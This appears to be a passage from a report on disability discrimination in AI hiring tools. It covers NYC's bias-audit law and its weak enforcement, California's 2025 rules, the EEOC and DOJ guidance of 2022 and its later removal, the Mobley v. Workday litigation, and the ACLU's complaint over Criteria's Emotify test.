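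The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires impact ratios for sex, race and ethnicity, and combinations of them, but not for disability or age. Auditors may leave out the ratio for any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law does not require employers to take any specific action if an audit shows a disparity, although other discrimination laws still apply. Employers may also pool data from companies hiring for different kinds of jobs, which can hide the disparities that Bommasani and colleagues found in individual positions.

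The law helps disabled applicants somewhat by requiring notices that list the qualifications or characteristics the tool assesses and explain how to request an accommodation. But under the rule, the law does not require employers to provide an alternative selection process, and a notice on a careers page need not be specific to a position. The rule also defines a candidate as someone who has submitted the necessary items in the format the employer requires, so a blind applicant who gives up on an inaccessible game may never appear in the audit data.

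Before the law took effect, CDT's newsletter *Flawed NYC AI Hiring Bill is a Cautionary Tale* (November 2021) said the city council had weakened the bill at the last minute, used vague language about audits and ignored disabled, older and LGBTQ+ workers. Givens said the law gave vendors a "fig leaf" for risky products. Adding disability to the required ratios would not have solved the problems of disclosure and averaging that CDT raised in 2020. Leaving disability out mattered more because the law required no other review that could have found disability discrimination.

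For *Null Compliance*, the first large study of compliance with the law, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers in late 2023 and found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The researchers could not tell how many of the other employers were breaking the law, because employers have wide discretion to decide whether their software is covered. Of the 26 employers that replied to a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them, and one said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in the city.

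The published audits looked favorable, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. Employers had omitted another 20% of ratios because the groups were too small. The researchers suspected that companies were withholding bad results, and auditors in a related study said some clients had paid for audits and then declined to publish them. *'Everyone Ignores' New York City's Workplace AI Law* (Ottaway, 2024) reported that by March 2024, lawyers who represent employers were calling the law a toothless flop.

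In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller concluded that New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law was "ineffective". The city had reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations in the same audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that three-quarters of the staff's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the right department.

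The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full, including better handling of complaints and closer review of audits, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. It declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints. The city council has since ordered a study of how algorithmic tools affect employees, under *Local Law No. 25* (2026).

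## How advocates, regulators and courts responded

CDT directed most of its government recommendations at two federal agencies. It wanted the EEOC to investigate hiring software without waiting for a rejected applicant to complain, and to update its guidance on hiring tests to cover disability explicitly. It also wanted the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which enforces antidiscrimination rules for government contractors, to make contractors keep records on disabled people who apply through these tools. A similar rule already covered the race and gender of online applicants. CDT acknowledged that the change would not capture all disability data.

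The EEOC published new guidance in May 2022 but has since taken it down. It also filed a brief supporting a job applicant who was suing a hiring-software vendor, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), a review by a law firm that represents employers. CDT had asked for investigations, but this brief supported a case the applicant had already brought. Neither of the documents that federal agencies published in 2022 includes the record-keeping proposal.

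Advocates and researchers soon began citing the report. Brookings quoted it in 2022 as part of a "broad consensus among experts" that hiring algorithms often harm disabled people. A 2024 brief from the University of Michigan's Ford School cited it in arguing that Michigan should hold employers to a higher standard. These citations show that the report became a common reference for people who wanted more regulation, but they don't test its claims.

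### Brown's testimony and California's rules

On April 30, 2021, Brown presented the report's argument to California's Fair Employment and Housing Council, which writes the state's rules on job discrimination. Brown pointed out that California already went further than the ADA in some ways. An employer whose test screened out disabled people had to show that no nondiscriminatory alternative was available or that using one would cause undue hardship. Under the state's rules, applicants also did not need statistical comparisons to prove that a test had screened them out.

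Brown asked the council to go further and make employers investigate a tool before using it. Employers would have to identify every way its design could screen out a disabled person. For each one, they would have to offer an accommodation, change the tool or provide another way to apply. If none of these worked, they could not use the tool. CDT's 2020 report had suggested that some tools might be unfit for use but gave no practical test, which Brown's proposal supplied. This standard is demanding because no employer can foresee how a test will affect people with every condition. Brown partly allowed for this by asking employers to disclose their tools, so that applicants could request accommodations nobody had anticipated.

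The testimony also opposed a California bill from the previous session that would have effectively protected employers from civil rights suits if they used "pretested" tools. The bill's check for disparate impact covered only groups that made up at least 2% of applicants, which would exclude many individual disabilities.

The council, now called the Civil Rights Council, later adopted rules on automated hiring systems. The rules took effect on October 1, 2025. Under them, a system that measures reaction time or dexterity may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and an employer may need to accommodate them. A game or puzzle likely to reveal a disability can count as an unlawful medical inquiry. Employers must also keep data from these systems for four years.

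But the rules do not include the duty to investigate that Brown wanted. Evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant if someone brings a claim, which gives employers a reason to test their tools without requiring them to.

### The federal guidance of 2022

The EEOC issued the main federal response, *The Americans with Disabilities Act and the Use of Software*, on May 12, 2022. It consists of 16 questions and answers, and many of its examples resemble CDT's.

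| Subject | CDT, 2020 | EEOC, 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Employment gaps | A resume screener rejects someone who took time off for cancer treatment | A chatbot rejects someone who stopped working to get treatment |
| Video interviews | Software scores an autistic applicant's eye contact | Software infers problem-solving ability from the speech of someone with a speech impediment |
| Games | A color-blind applicant cannot tell red dots from green ones | A blind applicant with a very good memory cannot play a memory game |
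| Personality tests | A test may screen out people with depression or anxiety | A question about optimism may screen out someone with major depression |
| Bias audits | Disabilities are too varied for statistics alone | "Each disability is unique", so a good average result proves little |
| What to measure | The skills that each function of the job requires | Necessary abilities, directly and not through traits that correlate with them |

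The guidance does not cite CDT's report, and the similarities do not show that CDT caused the guidance, because both organizations were applying the same statute to the same products. Brookings also notes that the EEOC held a hearing on employment algorithms in 2016, four years before CDT's report, and afterwards recognized that the algorithms might harm disabled people.

The EEOC improved on CDT's argument in places. In one of its examples, an applicant with post-traumatic stress disorder scores poorly on a test of how well people ignore distractions. The score may correctly predict that the applicant would struggle under the employer's usual conditions, but it may be wrong about how they would do with a quiet workstation or noise-cancelling headphones, which the employer might have to allow. CDT had made the same point about calculators and assistive devices. The EEOC's version is a better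 answer to vendors because it applies even to a validated test, meaning one shown to accurately measure or predict something important for the job.

The EEOC also encouraged employers to tell applicants in advance which traits a tool measures, how it measures them and which disabilities might lower the score. Someone who had received a poor score could ask the employer to reassess them in another way. If an applicant told the vendor about a problem and the vendor did nothing, the employer would probably be responsible, even if it never heard about the problem.

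The EEOC made a distinction about medical inquiries that CDT had not. It said that asking whether an applicant's friends describe them as "generally optimistic" is not a disability-related inquiry, even though the answer might have some connection with a mental health diagnosis. An employer may therefore ask the question, but could still break the screen-out rule by rejecting someone for their answer. This fits the view that *Karraker* probably does not cover ordinary trait tests.

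The EEOC was also more cautious than CDT about what employers should do. In a document with no legal force, it listed "promising practices" and said employers "may wish to avoid" tools that infer abilities from correlated traits. It did not propose an alternative track open to everyone or suggest that some tools were unfit for use.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Algorithms, Artificial Intelligence, and Disability Discrimination in Hiring* (2022) came out the same day as the EEOC's guidance and covers hiring by state and local governments. It is shorter but makes CDT's point about training data more directly. Some tools compare applicants with an employer's current successful staff, and the department warned that those staff may not include disabled people because employers have historically excluded them. The department also told employers to examine their tools before using them and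 regularly afterwards. In one of its examples, a state agency designs its hiring technology to be fair to blind applicants but still breaks the law because the technology discriminates against people with autism or epilepsy.

The American Association of People with Disabilities applauded the EEOC's guidance, according to Brookings. Geoghegan and Winters of the privacy group EPIC wrote in *EEOC and DOJ Put Employers on Notice of Algorithmic Discrimination Risks* (2022) that the guidance gave employers specific direction on avoiding ADA violations. Lawyers for employers treated the guidance as compliance advice. Fisher Phillips, for example, passed on the suggestion about consulting psychologists. Brookings thought that by inviting applicants to file complaints, the EEOC was signaling its willingness to sue.

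### The federal reversal

In January 2025, after Donald Trump returned to the presidency, the EEOC began removing its AI material from its website. Accounts differ on when it removed the ADA document. In mid-2026, the Justice Department's guidance was still on ADA.gov and referred readers to the EEOC document for more detail.

The removal did not change the law. The EEOC had written in the document that it was "not new policy" and only applied existing principles. Employers must still accommodate disabled applicants, justify criteria that screen them out and avoid medical examinations before a job offer. But employers and applicants have lost an official explanation of how those duties apply to a chatbot or a memory game. An employer might reasonably conclude that the EEOC is now less interested in such cases.

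The Trump administration has also moved against disparate impact, the theory that a neutral rule can be illegal if it disproportionately harms a protected group. Law360's *AARP Backs Disparate Impact Theory In AI Hiring Bias Suit* describes an April 2025 executive order to federal agencies on the subject. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Lawsuits Shaping Employment Law*, reports that a June 2026 federal memo argued that disparate impact enforcement contradicts Title VII, the main federal law against job discrimination by race, sex, religion and national origin.

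Title VII does not cover disability, so an argument about its wording does not apply directly to the ADA. The executive order could matter more, because lawyers often describe the ADA's screen-out rule as a form of disparate impact, and the EEOC could cite the order as a reason not to pursue screen-out cases. But a president cannot repeal part of a statute by executive order, and applicants can still bring their own lawsuits. The ADA also protects a single person whom a test screens out, so some claims do not depend on harm to a group.

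States can enforce their own laws too. In September 2026, the California Attorney General's Office reminded residents and businesses in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Guidance on Antidiscrimination Protections* (2026) that civil rights protections remained in place despite the federal changes. In practice, the reversal leaves more of the enforcement to states, advocacy groups and applicants who can find a lawyer.

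### Mobley v. Workday

The best-known private case is against Workday, whose software many large employers use to collect and screen job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued the company in 2023. According to Judge Rita Lin's July 2024 ruling, he alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform from 2017 onward and that every employer rejected him, in one case less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. (*Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, 2024).

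Many of the jobs required a Workday-branded assessment or a personality test. Mobley alleges that people with depression and anxiety are likely to do worse on these tests and that the software uses the results to recommend whom to reject. He also alleges that Workday's screening tools incorporate pymetrics.

Workday argued that federal discrimination law did not cover it because it was a software vendor, not an employer. Lin disagreed. The ADA, Title VII and the federal age discrimination law all define "employer" to include "any agent of" an employer. She found it plausible that Workday's customers had handed it part of their traditional job of deciding which candidates to reject or advance, which could make it liable as their agent. Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that this conclusion relied heavily on how much of the decision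 the software allegedly made. Lin rejected Mobley's other argument, that Workday was an employment agency, because he had not shown that it recruited candidates.

The EEOC filed a brief supporting Mobley's theory that a vendor could be liable, a position Seyfarth called novel. CDT and the EEOC's guidance had mostly used the idea of agency to make employers responsible for what their vendors do. Lin's approach would also make vendors responsible for their own conduct. That matters because much of CDT's advice is for vendors, who make most of the decisions about how a test works.

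The case has progressed less on disability than on age. In May 2025, Lin allowed Mobley to pursue a nationwide collective action on behalf of applicants aged 40 or over, but this covered only the age claims, according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025).

In March 2026, Lin dismissed a disability claim by another plaintiff, Jill Hughes, who has asthma and has survived cancer. The plaintiffs had not explained in their complaint how the software could have identified those conditions. Lin gave them until March 27 to correct the problems, according to HR Dive. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, Bussing doubted that a screening tool could tell that someone had cancer or asthma.

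Hughes's new version of the claim is close to CDT's example of an applicant with an employment gap for cancer treatment. She alleges that hiring software can detect signs of illness such as employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. Lin refused to dismiss the claim on June 22, 2026.

Some news coverage overstated how much the ruling supported this theory. In *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain that Workday had argued only that Hughes did not have permission to add the new allegations. Lin decided that she did. Underwood noted on *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast from the same law firm, Duane Morris, that Workday had not challenged whether the allegations were sufficient. Lin therefore did not decide whether the proxy theory is sound or whether Workday's software works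 that way.

Bussing's doubt only partly answers the theory, because software can harm someone who has had cancer without detecting the disease, by lowering the score of anyone with a long gap. Hughes will still have to prove that Workday's software did this to her and that she lost a job opportunity as a result.

Workday denies the claims. Sunil (2026), in *Workday to face lawsuit over hiring bias in AI-driven HR software*, quotes Workday's statement that the technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". This does not fully answer Hughes, whose claim is about proxies for such traits. The company also says that it tests its products rigorously and that its tools do not make hiring decisions. Whether the tools make decisions matters to the agency theory, which depends on how much of the decision employers delegate.

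In the same ruling, Lin allowed claims under California's discrimination law to go ahead, even for applicants who live elsewhere. The plaintiffs allege that Workday designs and runs its screening tools from its California headquarters, and she found that connection sufficient at this stage. If that reasoning holds, California's law could cover a large share of the hiring software used nationwide, because many technology companies are based there.

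Few other lawsuits have challenged these tools. Sunil reports that experts say this is partly because applicants don't know when an employer has used AI, which is also why CDT wanted employers to give detailed notice.

### The complaint against Criteria

On October 6, 2026, the ACLU (2026) and its Northern California affiliate asked the California Civil Rights Department to investigate Criteria Corporation, a vendor of hiring tests. Brown had urged the same department, under its earlier name, to investigate such tools on its own initiative.

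The complaint focuses on Emotify, a test that Criteria sells as a measure of emotional intelligence. Applicants match facial expressions to descriptions of emotions. CDT had criticized this kind of test in 2020, arguing that it would screen out autistic people who could do the job. The ACLU makes that argument too, but it relies more on the ban on medical examinations, which CDT had mentioned only briefly. The ACLU says Emotify closely resembles clinical tests for autism and related conditions, so giving it to applicants before a job offer is probably illegal under the ADA and California law.

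The case for applying the medical examination rule is stronger here than it would be for an ordinary personality test. But the employer in *Karraker* used a clinical test, while Emotify is a hiring product that allegedly resembles clinical tests. The investigators would have to decide whether the resemblance is close enough, and whether the results are likely to reveal that someone is autistic. California's 2025 rules may help the ACLU because under them a game or puzzle can be a medical inquiry.

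The complaint is not independent support for CDT's view. Luria and colleagues thanked Olga Akselrod and Brian Dimmick, the two ACLU lawyers who speak for the complaint in the announcement, for commenting on a draft of *Screened Out*. The announcement gives no figures on how autistic applicants score on Emotify and includes no response from Criteria. In it, the ACLU also raises concerns about the company's cognitive and personality tests and its AI video interviews, which it says may work less well for disabled applicants and people with accents.
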